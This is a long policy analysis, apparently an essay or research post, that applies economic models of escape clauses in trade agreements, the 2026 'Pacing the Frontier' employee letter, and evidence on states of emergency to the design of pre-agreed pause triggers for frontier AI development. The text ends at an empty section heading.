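Trade economists and political scientists have worked out this reasoning in more detail than anyone in AI policy. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001), the best-known version, sets out to explain why almost all trade agreements let members suspend their commitments.

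### Uncertain pressure and the cost of escape

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two governments have promised each other low tariffs. Each would gain this year by raising its own tariffs while the other kept its promise, but if both raise them, both end up worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the temptation to raise tariffs changes from year to year. A government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and its firms' profits, and it cares more about profits when firms can press it harder. A sudden fall in import prices might double that pressure. Each government knows how much pressure it faces this year, but not how much the other faces or what either will face next year.

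Let $B$ be what a government would gain this year by raising its tariffs, which is larger when pressure is higher. Without an escape clause, the only thing that holds it back is the loss of future cooperation, because the other government would respond with high tariffs forever. It keeps its promise as long as

$$B < \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(P - N),$$

where $P$ is the average yearly value of cooperation, $N$ is the average yearly value of a tariff war, and $\delta$ is how much the government values next year compared with this one. An agreement meant to last has to satisfy this condition in its worst year. If pressure can ever rise high enough to violate it, the agreement will break sooner or later.

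Rosendorff and Milner then add an escape clause. A government may raise its tariffs for one period if it pays a cost $k$, after which it goes back to cooperating. Let $K$ be the highest cost it would pay rather than leave for good. Its behaviour then depends on how $B$, $k$ and $K$ compare:

- If $B$ is less than $k$, escaping isn't worth the cost and the government keeps its promise.
- If $B$ is at least $k$, and $k$ is no higher than $K$, it pays and escapes for a year.
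- If $B$ and $k$ are both higher than $K$, it breaks the agreement.

In trade, a government that suspends its obligations might cut a tariff on some other product, compensate foreign exporters, or put the protected industry through a painful restructuring plan. Nobody has to force the government to do this, because doing it publicly shows that it intends to resume its obligations. The international institution only has to tell the other members whether the government followed through.

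If the penalty for using an escape clause is too low, governments use it in most years and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is too high, a government in serious trouble will prefer to leave the agreement, and the clause serves no purpose. Rosendorff and Milner illustrate both problems with exchange rates. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed rates after the Second World War, a country could devalue in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term economists couldn't define precisely, and governments used this provision often. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which linked currencies before the euro, became stricter over time about changes to exchange rates, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. Both cases fit the model but are weak tests of it, since currency crises have many other causes.

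The model also implies that escape clauses make agreements easier to sign. The political scientist James Fearon had pointed out that governments bargain harder over a deal the longer they expect to live with its terms. An escape clause makes those terms less final. Neither government knows which of them will need relief first, which also helps. An AI agreement might benefit in the same way, because a government that couldn't predict how its voters would react to an accident would be reluctant to sign without a way to respond.

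### A worked example

Suppose the pressure on a government is equally likely each year to take any value from 0 to 100, measured by how much the government would lose by ignoring it. The government would lose 80 by breaking the agreement. That loss could be the value of future cooperation. If the agreement is worth 20 a year and the government values each year at 80% of the one before, future cooperation is worth $20 \times (0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots) = 80$.

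Without a clause, the government keeps the agreement when pressure is below 80 and breaks it when pressure is higher, which happens in 20% of years. The agreement therefore has a $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ chance of surviving five years. The table compares this with the chances under clauses of different costs.

| Cost of using the clause | Years in which the government uses it | Yearly chance of a break | Chance of surviving five years |
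|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | – | 20% | 33% |
| 90 | 0% | 20% | 33% |
| 60 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 0% | 100% |

The clause costing 90 is useless because breaking the agreement costs less. The clause costing 5 prevents every break, but the government suspends its promise in 19 years out of 20. The clause costing 60 does much better. In 20% of years, it replaces a broken agreement with a limited measure. Supporters of triggers tend to overlook its drawback, which is that in another 20% of years, when pressure is between 60 and 80, the government takes a limited measure although it would have held firm without the clause.

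A clause costing 79 would avoid most of that. The government would use it in only 21% of years and would still never break the agreement. But designers don't know the cost of breaking the agreement that precisely. If it turned out to be 75, the government would never use a clause costing 79, while one costing 60 would still work. The government would use the lower-cost clause more often, but that clause leaves a margin for error in the designers' estimate.

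A government can also have less to lose from breaking the agreement after it has signed. With an election coming, it may value next year at only 60% of this one, which reduces the value of future cooperation from 80 to $20 \times 0.6/0.4 = 30$. Without a clause, it would break the agreement whenever pressure rose above 30, or in 70% of years. A clause with a penalty of 60 would no longer help. A penalty of 25 would prevent the break, but the government would use the clause in 75% of years. Rosendorff and Milner also conclude that governments which care less about the future generally need a clause with a lower penalty.

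### What the example leaves out

The main simplification is treating the cost of breaking the agreement as fixed at 80. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government that breaks the agreement loses future cooperation, whose value depends partly on how often members use the clause. If they use it in 95% of years, little cooperation is left to lose, and the cost of breaking must be far below 80. Even the clause that costs 60 to use interrupts cooperation in two years out of five, which should lower the cost of breaking somewhat. If that cost fell below 60, the clause would stop preventing breaks. However, a government that breaks the agreement would also lose the valuable right to escape, which raises the cost of breaking, so the net effect depends on the relative size of the two effects.

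The example also treats each year's pressure as independent of the last. That may be reasonable for import prices, but public fear of AI is likely to persist from one month to the next, and AI systems are becoming more capable over time. If the highest possible pressure rose from 100 to 160, an agreement without a clause would break in half of all years. The government would use the clause costing 60 more often, in about 63% of years, but would still prefer using it to breaking the agreement.

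An AI accident might also alarm both countries at once, whereas Rosendorff and Milner assume that pressure in one country is unrelated to pressure in the other. They say dropping this assumption wouldn't change their central result. Shared alarm might even help a pause, since both governments would want to stop.

Finally, the clause in the model doesn't affect the amount of political pressure, so firms don't lobby harder because it exists. In other models they do, and the opposing case starts from those models.

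### Governments that exaggerate

A government that wants to use an escape clause has a reason to exaggerate the pressure it faces. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, analysed this problem for tariffs. In their model, as in Rosendorff and Milner's, only the government knows how much pressure it is under.

Bagwell and Staiger represent an escape clause as two tariff ceilings, a low one for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times. If the ceilings are 10% and 30%, a government that wants a 15% tariff because of mild lobbying can declare an exceptional situation and charge 15%. Any other government that wants more than 10% will do the same, so the lower ceiling restrains nobody. Bagwell and Staiger prove that such a clause is no better than a single ceiling if governments lose nothing by using it.

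They then look at three ways to discourage governments from using the clause. One is to require any government that invokes it to set a tariff of exactly 30%. The government that wanted 15% would rather stay at 10%, while one that wanted 28% would still use the clause. But some governments would then set higher tariffs than they want, which hurts both them and their trading partners.

Another option is to make the government pay its trading partner an amount that rises with the tariff. If both governments care enough about the future, such payments can lead them to choose the tariffs that are best for them jointly. World Trade Organization members moved in the other direction when they agreed that a government using the safeguard need not compensate exporters for the first three years if it meets certain criteria. Bagwell and Staiger regard this as a reason for caution.

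But under the same agreement, using the clause has a different drawback, a waiting period. A government that protects an industry for a certain time must then wait equally long before protecting it again. A government that uses the clause for a mild problem may therefore be unable to use it for a serious one later. Bagwell and Staiger show that a clause with a waiting period can make both governments better off than a single ceiling. Their proof covers the case where all levels of pressure are equally likely, both governments are patient, and the higher ceiling is only slightly above the lower one.

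The first of these remedies would carry over to AI fairly well. A government that used the trigger might have to halt all training at its own frontier companies for 60 days, rather than halting only the model that was causing the most embarrassment. A waiting period between pauses would be a bad idea. An industry that has just had three years of protection can usually survive a wait before it gets more, but a waiting period for AI would forbid another pause even if a second model failed its safety tests a month after the first.

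Bagwell and Staiger also mention that the WTO may have hoped to investigate governments' claims directly instead of requiring them to give something up in return. Direct investigation is more promising for AI than for trade, because a safety test is easier to check than a minister's account of the lobbying he faces. Foreign experts could repeat a failed test if they had access to the model.

A trade safeguard formally depends on injury to an industry, and the injured industry is usually also the one lobbying, so the clause tends to be available when the government needs it. An AI trigger based on safety tests, however, depends on danger, which the public may not notice. Voters might be furious about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide even though every frontier model had passed its tests. The government would then be unable to use the trigger and would have to improvise. A trigger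 designed to relieve pressure would need conditions that cover the events likely to frighten people, including some that specialists consider minor.

### The argument applied to AI

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is an early and influential version of the argument as applied to AI. It proposes that a developer or government commit in advance to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if they aren't. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

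People who have disagreed about the risk for years can both accept a commitment to pause if a specified capability appears, without first settling their disagreement. Suppose a pause would cost \$10 billion. Someone who sees a 5% chance that the capability will appear this decade expects the commitment to cost \$0.5 billion, which is cheap for a promise that reassures everyone else. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects it to cost \$6 billion, but gets a pause in the situation they fear.

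The sceptic's calculation is right only if the test rarely gives false alarms. With the single test in the earlier example, a sceptic who thinks none of the year's 20 models are dangerous should expect two unnecessary pauses a year. A sceptic who noticed this would demand a very high threshold, and the disagreement about risk would become a disagreement about where to set the threshold.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Chatham House, applies similar reasoning to international agreements. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding limits on AI nearly impossible for now, but that a crisis could suddenly make them possible. It therefore recommends that governments draft treaties beforehand, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Its model is an American-led amendment to the Montreal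 Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment, which covers the refrigerants known as HFCs, was fully drafted years before governments were willing to adopt it in Kigali in 2016.

They want each country to have emergency powers that take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions. A government could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, subject to courts and transparency rules. They also recommend building shutdown mechanisms into AI systems, since a legal power to stop a model is of little use if nobody can stop it quickly.

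This supports the case for triggers only indirectly, in that a government with a decent draft treaty has less reason to improvise a bad one. A treaty drafted in advance isn't a trigger, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that whether governments use it will depend on political will at the time. They also treat public alarm partly as an opportunity, because it weakens the vetoes that block agreement in normal times. They want governments to respond to the alarm quickly and well, which could still mean quite severe restrictions.

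### The companies' proposals

AI companies and their employees made similar proposals in 2026. In June, *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay about AI systems taking over the development of their successors, called for an option to pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI advances extremely fast while political institutions move extremely slowly. If he is right, that is a good reason to agree on triggers early, because a slow institution can spend several years negotiating a rule and then apply it in a day.

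On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi). They were asking for the ability to slow development, not for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A copy of the signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names or anonymous entries, 47% from Anthropic and 29% from OpenAI. The next day, Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 1,200, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

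The signatories had a practical reason to want their government involved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described industry leaders as increasingly convinced that a slowdown might soon be necessary, though none of their companies could risk slowing down alone. The governments in Rosendorff and Milner's model face the same problem when lowering tariffs.

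Several signatories said in public comments that methods for pacing AI should be developed before a crisis. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, thought that an attempt to pace AI could easily do more harm than good. He signed anyway because, if someone does attempt it, he would prefer a method researched beforehand to one rushed out in a crisis. Dawn Song of Meta wrote that such a measure "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis", and warned against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risk. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put AI in the hands of a few people, and wrote that inventing a mechanism in a crisis "is a sure way to get a bad mechanism".

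The comments are also decent evidence for Karnofsky's claim that people with different views of the risk can support the same preparations. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", but both signed the same text. They agreed only to develop tools, though, and would probably disagree about when to use them.

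Some signatories want the tools for more than limited measures. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that governments might urgently need either a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", and wanted the infrastructure for both. This weakens the argument that preparation prevents harsh restrictions, because inspectors and chip registers make a ten-year ban easier to enforce as well as a 60-day pause. In the worked example, preparation could lower the cost of harsher measures as well as the cost of the clause.

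Preparation may look better when compared with what governments would do without it. thezvi argues that without groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate when they need to or do so "via much worse mechanisms". An enforceable ban might be harsher than an unenforceable one but less arbitrary.

Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match it. A trigger needs evidence, and evaluators with that kind of access could supply it before anything went wrong in public.

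The companies have their own reasons to prefer triggers. A pause with known conditions and a known length is much easier to plan for than a ban that a legislature passes hastily out of fear, and a company that already meets the conditions may gain an advantage over competitors that don't. Their argument may still be right, but their support is weak evidence that a trigger would satisfy anyone else.

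### Whether AI is enough like trade

Rosendorff and Milner noticed that most arms control treaties lack temporary escape clauses, even though several allow withdrawal. They suggest that governments face fewer political surprises in arms control, where the public and interest groups are less organised and the military often helps negotiate the treaty. AI seems closer to trade in this respect, because companies, unions, parents and investors all have strong views about it, and a single incident can change what they demand.

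The pattern in arms control may also have a less encouraging explanation. A year of high tariffs does damage that the other side can tolerate, but a year of unrestricted missile building might not be reversible. Escape clauses work only if the other side can safely wait for the escaping member to return. A temporary pause in AI development meets this condition, since a rival loses nothing when its competitor stops for two months. But a country temporarily released from a cap on training might build a system that gives it a permanent advantage. This is another reason to apply the trade model to clauses that pause development and not to clauses that lift limits on it.

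### Who would pay for the escape

When a country limits steel imports, foreign steelmakers lose sales, and the compensation the country owes for using an escape clause makes up for that harm. If a country halts only its own AI companies, foreign companies may gain customers and time to catch up. The pause itself hurts the country, so no one has to impose a penalty, and the country has no reason to exaggerate the emergency.

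A government may have good reason to ignore a trigger, however. If it is losing ground to a rival, any restriction does it more harm, whether agreed in advance or improvised. It would then do nothing until pressure became extreme, and the trigger would go unused in moderate emergencies, when it might have done the most good.

A joint pause would remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing but bring back the problem that Bagwell and Staiger analysed. A government whose companies are behind would benefit from frequent pauses, especially if they could keep building data centres during them. The agreement would therefore have to place a burden on the government that pulls the trigger, such as keeping its own companies paused for an extra month or requiring it to let the other side's experts repeat the test. Either would be unpopular at home, which would discourage needless pauses but might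 also make a government hesitate in a real emergency.

It also matters who bears the losses within each country. The losses in the models are losses to the government, and companies' losses affect the government only as far as the companies can put pressure on it. Frontier developers are few, rich and well connected, so they can do this very effectively. A pause that would be a modest expense for the economy as a whole could be so politically damaging that no minister would order it. Compensating the companies for lost revenue would reduce their resistance, but voters may object to paying the makers of a dangerous model for having to stop.

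### Whether a limited pause would satisfy a frightened public

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the escape clause gives a government everything it would have gained that year by breaking the agreement, minus the cost of using the clause. This assumption makes sense for a steel industry that wants a tariff and gets one, but it is much stronger when applied to people who fear AI will kill them and hear that the companies will resume work in 60 days.

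The worked example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a pause removes only a share $s$ of the pressure, while breaking the agreement and imposing a ban would remove all of it. With pressure $p$, doing nothing costs the government $p$, using the trigger costs $k + (1-s)p$, and breaking the agreement costs 80. To prevent a break even when pressure is at its maximum of 100, the trigger must satisfy

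$$k + 100(1-s) \le 80, \quad \text{or} \quad k \le 100s - 20.$$

If the pause removes 80% of the pressure, a trigger costing 60 still prevents every break. If it removes half, the cost can't exceed 30, and a trigger costing 60 would never be used. If it removes less than 20%, no trigger can prevent every break, even one that costs nothing. The case for relief therefore doesn't require a pause to satisfy everyone, but a government that expects it to satisfy few people must keep the cost of using it very low.

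A pause that ended because a company had fixed one fault would clearly not satisfy everyone. More than 50,000 people have signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the letter asks for the prohibition to remain until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". Fixing one fault would meet neither condition.

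But the people who sign such letters don't necessarily decide whether a government breaks an agreement. Many voters may only want proof that someone is in charge, and a prompt, visible pause could be enough for them. A pause would come closer to what the letter's supporters want if independent scientists had to approve the restart and publish their reasons, but it would probably last longer and cost the companies more.

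Nobody knows how large $s$ would be for an AI pause, but researchers could get a rough estimate fairly cheaply with a survey. They could describe the same serious accident to several thousand people, telling some that the government had done nothing, others that it had started a 60-day pause agreed in advance, and the rest that it had improvised the same pause that morning. They would then ask everyone whether they wanted a permanent ban. If the agreed pause reduced support for a ban by more than the improvised one did, that would be direct evidence that agreeing on a trigger beforehand has its own calming effect. The result would probably be too optimistic, because people reading about an imaginary accident are calmer than people living through a real one.

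## The case that triggers provoke harsher demands

Rosendorff and Milner treat the political pressure on a government as independent of its agreements. Critics of triggers expect the agreement itself to affect that pressure. If a government may pause frontier AI once the pressure is high enough, anyone who wants a pause has a reason to add to it. Campaigns that used to have different demands can unite behind the agreed threshold. A pause may also frighten people who weren't worried before, and its restrictions may outlast the danger.

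### Lobbying because the clause exists

Trade economists have analysed the lobbying argument most carefully. Buzard (2020), in *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, started from a model like Bagwell and Staiger's and gave each country a lobby for the industry that competes with imports. Events unfold in four steps:

1. Two governments sign a tariff agreement.
2. An outside shock, such as a surge in imports, may raise the pressure for protection.
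3. Each lobby decides how much to spend on raising it further.
4. Each government sets its tariff.

A government gives its industry's profits a weight $\gamma(s,e)$, which depends on the shock $s$ and on lobbying $e$. More lobbying raises the weight, though each extra dollar raises it by less than the last. The lobby chooses $e$ to maximise $\pi(\tau) - e$, where $\pi(\tau)$ is the industry's profit at the resulting tariff $\tau$. The lobby therefore has no reason to spend unless the agreement allows the tariff to rise.

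If the agreement fixes an exact tariff, the lobby spends nothing. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Agreements* (Buzard, 2014) had shown this in an earlier version of the model. If the agreement sets a ceiling, the lobby spends just enough to push the tariff up to it, and the government never sets a lower one. By contrast, Bagwell and Staiger, who assume that all pressure comes from outside shocks, expect governments to stay below the ceiling in years when pressure is low.

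A government can therefore choose a ceiling to control how much lobbying it will face. Buzard builds on Giovanni Maggi and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare, who argued in *A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements* (2007) that governments sign such agreements partly to protect themselves from their own lobbies. In their model, the prospect of high tariffs draws too much investment into the protected industry, and a government can prevent this by committing in advance. It may still prefer a ceiling to an exact tariff, because a ceiling keeps the lobby active and politicians like the campaign contributions it makes.

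In Buzard's model, governments want less lobbying because she counts the money spent on it as a loss to them. Buzard (2016) points out in the earlier *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* that under the standard formula, a government is always better off with more pressure and would never discourage it. The choice of formula therefore affects how much a government minds the lobbying, but not the lobby's reason to spend.

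An escape clause lets the lobby aim for the higher ceiling. Suppose the ceilings are again 10% in normal times and 30% in emergencies, each extra percentage point earns the steel industry \$10 million, and creating enough pressure to count as an emergency costs \$100 million in lobbying. Even in a year when imports are stable, the industry can spend \$100 million to gain \$200 million from the extra 20 points. It does so every year, so the 10% ceiling never applies.

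Buzard proves this result for a clause that depends on total political pressure. The proof assumes that pressure from shocks and pressure from lobbying are independent and add together, and that the lobby wants a tariff above the emergency ceiling. No government in the model has to lie, since the pressure it reports is real.

This weakens the main safeguard in the case for relief, that governments won't overuse a clause if using it has a downside for them. If the government compensates foreign exporters, the industry still gets the whole tariff while taxpayers bear nearly all the cost, so the industry's lobby has no reason to hold back. A waiting period, though unsuitable for AI, restrains the lobby because an industry that gets protection now can't get it again until the period ends.

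Another remedy is to base the clause on something the lobby can't change. The World Trade Organization lets a member protect an industry only if there is evidence that imports have caused it serious injury, and only as much as needed to remedy that injury. A lobby may still push its government to break the agreement openly, but it can't claim an emergency in an ordinary year. The drawback is that a government under pressure from steelworkers gets no help if imports haven't surged. Buzard suggests this could be one reason governments rarely use the safeguard and industries may prefer to lobby for anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices.

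Designers of an AI trigger face the same choice. Campaigners can set off a trigger that depends on public alarm more easily than one that depends on safety tests. Broadening the conditions to cover frightening events would help the trigger relieve pressure, but would also make it easier to manipulate.

Buzard also finds that patience can work against an agreement. A patient government is less tempted to break its promise, but a patient lobby will spend more today to destroy an agreement if it expects high tariffs for years afterwards. Even very patient governments may then have to accept a higher tariff ceiling from the start. The closest equivalent in AI is a campaign for a permanent ban, which would gain more from the collapse of an agreement that permits development than from a 60-day pause under it.

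### The worked example with more pressure

In the earlier example, pressure ranged evenly from 0 to 100, and the penalty was 80 for breaking the agreement and 60 for using the clause. Suppose the clause adds 20 to the pressure every year, so that it ranges from 20 to 120. The government uses the clause whenever pressure is above 60, which happens in 60% of years instead of 40%. It still never breaks the agreement, because the penalty for using the clause is still smaller.

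The extra pressure does more harm if the permitted pause is weaker than what the public demands. If the pause removes only 80% of the pressure $p$, the government's loss from using it is $60 + 0.2p$. The government then does nothing when $p$ is below 75, pauses when $p$ is between 75 and 100 (25% of years), and breaks the agreement when $p$ is above 100 (20% of years). If the pause removes only half the pressure, the government never uses it, and it breaks the agreement whenever $p$ is above 80.

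| Clause | Pressure added by the clause | Share of pressure a pause removes | Years with a pause | Yearly chance of a break | Chance of surviving five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 20% | 33% |
| Costs 60 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Costs 60 | 20 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Costs 60 | 20 | 80% | 25% | 20% | 33% |
| Costs 60 | 20 | 50% | 0% | 40% | 8% |

If a pause removes 80% of the pressure, the agreement is no safer than it would be without the clause, and companies also have to put up with the pauses. If a pause removes only half the pressure, the agreement is twice as likely to break in a given year as it would be without the clause. Lowering the cost of the clause to 20 would prevent those breaks, but the government would then pause in 80% of years.

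All this assumes that the clause adds 20 to the pressure. If it added only 5, a pause that removed 80% of the pressure would cut the yearly chance of a break from 20% to 5%. The critics therefore need to show that a trigger would add a lot of pressure.

### Who would lobby over an AI trigger

Companies have had no international AI trigger to lobby over, so how they would act has to be inferred from Buzard's model. The most likely supporters of a pause are the paused company's rivals. If a 60-day pause on the leader's model would move \$500 million of profit to a competitor, the competitor would be willing to spend almost that much to bring the pause about. It could pay experts to look for failures in the leader's model, send the results to officials and journalists, and insist that its own model was too different to be covered. A developer further behind might favour pausing everyone at the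 frontier, since it could use the time to catch up.

Campaigners who want a much longer halt would also push to use the trigger, hoping to extend the pause once it had started. Unions might join them if the model threatened their members' jobs. Firms that test AI systems would get more work. A government whose companies were falling behind might press for a joint pause and say its concern was safety.

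The paused company and its investors would lobby against the pause, as would the firms that sell it chips and computing power and businesses that have built products on its model. In trade, by contrast, the people who lose from a tariff are mostly consumers, who each lose a little and rarely organise. If the pause would cost the leading developer \$2 billion, it could outspend the rival in the example four to one. Lobbying might then leave a trigger unused when it was needed, which is the opposite of what critics fear. Buzard's model can't predict which side would win, because it includes only one lobby per country and no lobby for low tariffs.

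Rivals could even make a trigger more accurate, because they have a reason to search for dangers that the developer would rather not find, and officials can repeat a test before acting on the result. But a rival would report the leader's failures and keep quiet about similar failures of its own. Testing all comparable models as soon as one fails, and pausing every one that also fails, would remove much of the advantage of this selective reporting.

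### A common target for campaigns

People who are unhappy about AI want different things. Some parents want limits on chatbots for children, artists want payment for their work, unions want to protect jobs, and others want to prevent human extinction. Suppose changing a government's policy takes 300,000 letters about a single demand, and five groups can each persuade 100,000 people to write to their legislators. All five groups will fail if each campaigns for a different demand.

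Suppose an agreement includes a public threshold for pausing. All five groups can demand that the government invoke the pause, and it receives 500,000 letters. Journalists can report how close each new model comes to the threshold, and a minister who does nothing has to explain why. Once the groups have won a pause together, they can use their shared mailing lists and recent victory to campaign for a ban. The deadline in the seabed mining rules may have given campaigners a similar target.

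But a threshold also lets ministers answer that independent experts agreed on the limit and the model is well below it, which is easier to defend than a personal judgment that the model seems fine. The groups may not unite either, because artists gain little from a trigger that concerns biological weapons. The common target may even make demands milder, if some people who would otherwise have demanded a ban settle for the agreed pause. However, the ministers' answer would become a liability if a model below the threshold caused a disaster.

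### The pause as a warning

Voters know governments don't like stopping their own AI companies. When a government does it anyway, voters can reasonably infer that officials have seen something bad, and some voters will want more than a temporary pause.

The earlier safety test, which is right about nine models in ten, shows how large this effect could be. If one model in 20 is dangerous, someone who knows these figures would put the risk from a new model at 5% before the test and 32% after an alarm. If people start to demand a ban when they put the risk above 25%, every alarm, true or false, will lead them to demand one.

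A passed test has the opposite effect, reducing the estimate to 0.6%. Since 14% of models set off the alarm, the average estimate after the test is

$$0.14 \times 32\% + 0.86 \times 0.6\% \approx 5\%,$$

which is where it started. People who reason consistently won't become more worried on average because a test exists. They may still demand more bans, because without a test they would have stayed at 5% and demanded none.

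If the public is already very worried, the same test can reduce the demand for bans. Suppose people initially put the risk at 30%, which is high enough for them to want a ban. They should then expect 66% of models to pass, and each pass lowers their estimate to below 5%. So a trigger is more likely to provoke harsher demands when the public is calm than when it is already frightened. Real people probably react more strongly to alarms than to passes, because a passed test is less newsworthy.

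The cost that discourages governments from overusing a trigger also makes a pause more alarming to voters. If they know that a pause costs billions, they will assume that only something serious could have justified it. An automatic trigger should cause less alarm, because voters would learn that a model had failed a test and wouldn't have to wonder what secret information the government had acted on.

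The early months of Covid-19 offer some indirect evidence. A study of 180 countries from January to June 2020, reported by the German science news service idw, found that countries were more likely to declare a state of emergency if others in their region had already done so. One government's declaration may have alarmed its neighbours' citizens. But the virus was also crossing borders, and governments copy each other, so the pattern would probably have appeared even without public alarm. The study also found that countries better prepared for a pandemic were less likely to declare an emergency, which suggests that people or officials are calmer when they have a plan. Travel bans after international health alarms are a closer comparison.

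### Measures that outlast the emergency

The economist Robert Higgs developed the "ratchet" argument in the 1980s. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* explains the argument that governments expand their powers in a crisis and never fully give them up afterwards, because they have grown used to them. The emergency President Truman declared over Korea in 1950 later helped to justify sending troops to Vietnam and remained in force until 1976. Egypt's state of emergency lasted from 1981 to 2012.

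A pause in AI development could last too long in a similar way. A government could set up an office to run the pause, give it the power to inspect data centres, and require an official to approve the restart after 60 days. If a model later caused an accident, people would blame that official, but the official would face no consequences for an extra month of delay. The pause would therefore continue, and the office would find other uses for its inspectors. By the next incident, its inspection powers would seem normal, and people who wanted the government to do more would have to ask for something harsher. If each emergency added ten restrictions and the government later repealed seven, five emergencies would leave 15 in place.

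The ratchet would also increase lobbying. If everyone expects a 60-day pause to last two years, campaigners have much more to gain from starting one and companies have much more to lose.

AI companies are better placed than ordinary citizens to keep emergency restrictions from becoming permanent. A paused developer loses money every day and can afford excellent lawyers, whereas a citizen who loses the right to protest is one of millions affected. The restrictions most likely to last are probably those that large companies don't mind, such as expensive reporting rules that burden smaller competitors more.

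### How governments use emergency constitutions

The best data on whether having emergency powers makes governments more likely to use them come from national constitutions, nine in ten of which have rules for declaring an emergency. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt give these provisions two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who must agree and how many kinds of event qualify. The second measures how much extra power the government gains, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press.

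Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, used these scores to study the first wave of Covid-19, in which 99 governments declared emergencies by 10 May 2020. Governments that stood to gain more power were much more likely to declare one. A score 0.1 higher for power gained went with about 2.3 times the odds of a declaration on any given day (the coefficient is 8.15, and $e^{0.815} \approx 2.3$). Ease of declaring had no clear effect, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

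Governments were also more likely to declare an emergency when recorded infections were higher, so Bjørnskov and Voigt go too far in concluding that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their evidence that power attracts governments is still fairly strong, and it fits what some governments did with the power. During the period, 52% of autocracies with large emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with small ones. There was no clear difference of this kind among democracies.

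*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments declared more emergencies after natural disasters when it was easier to do so, but not after political unrest. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of 79 countries, found that governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, perhaps because they expected voters to dislike it.

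The evidence on the ratchet is mixed. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examined 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries quickly returned to their earlier protection of civil liberties. The return took longer where the constitution gave the government more emergency power. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of that difference may come from the wars and unrest that led to the emergencies, since these can damage a democracy by themselves.

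These findings suggest that an AI trigger should give the government that uses it as little new power as possible. An order to stop training one model for 60 days would be less attractive to an ambitious minister than the emergency powers that Wilkinson and colleagues propose, which would let governments demand data from companies. The comparison with states of emergency has limits, because those mainly restrict citizens, whereas a government that pauses its own AI companies may weaken itself against a rival.

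### Time limits and outside approval

The obvious reply to the ratchet argument is to make emergency measures expire. *This time is different?* recommends a fixed time limit for every emergency and automatic expiry of laws passed during it, and suggests letting courts review what the government did. *Permanent Emergency*, a comparison of democratic constitutions, argues that they cover how emergencies start in far more detail than how they end, so the ratchet may partly reflect careless drafting.

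Time limits don't always hold. Turkey's government declared a three-month emergency after the failed coup of July 2016 and kept extending it for two years. During that time, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024), it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to give the president more power. An international agreement could make extensions harder by requiring the other members' consent, but a pause with a fixed end date might expire before the model is safe.

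Requiring independent approval is another common safeguard, but it can drive governments outside the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 unlawful emergencies among 853 declarations, or 13%. Emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. One explanation is that governments that expected a refusal declared emergencies without approval. A government that needed a foreign safety institute's permission to pause a model might likewise pause it without permission, which would be the kind of ad hoc restriction that a trigger is supposed to prevent.

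Looser rules may not solve this problem. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that more permissive emergency provisions were associated with a higher risk of unlawful government behaviour during the pandemic, so governments apparently exceeded even broad powers.

### Pressure without a trigger

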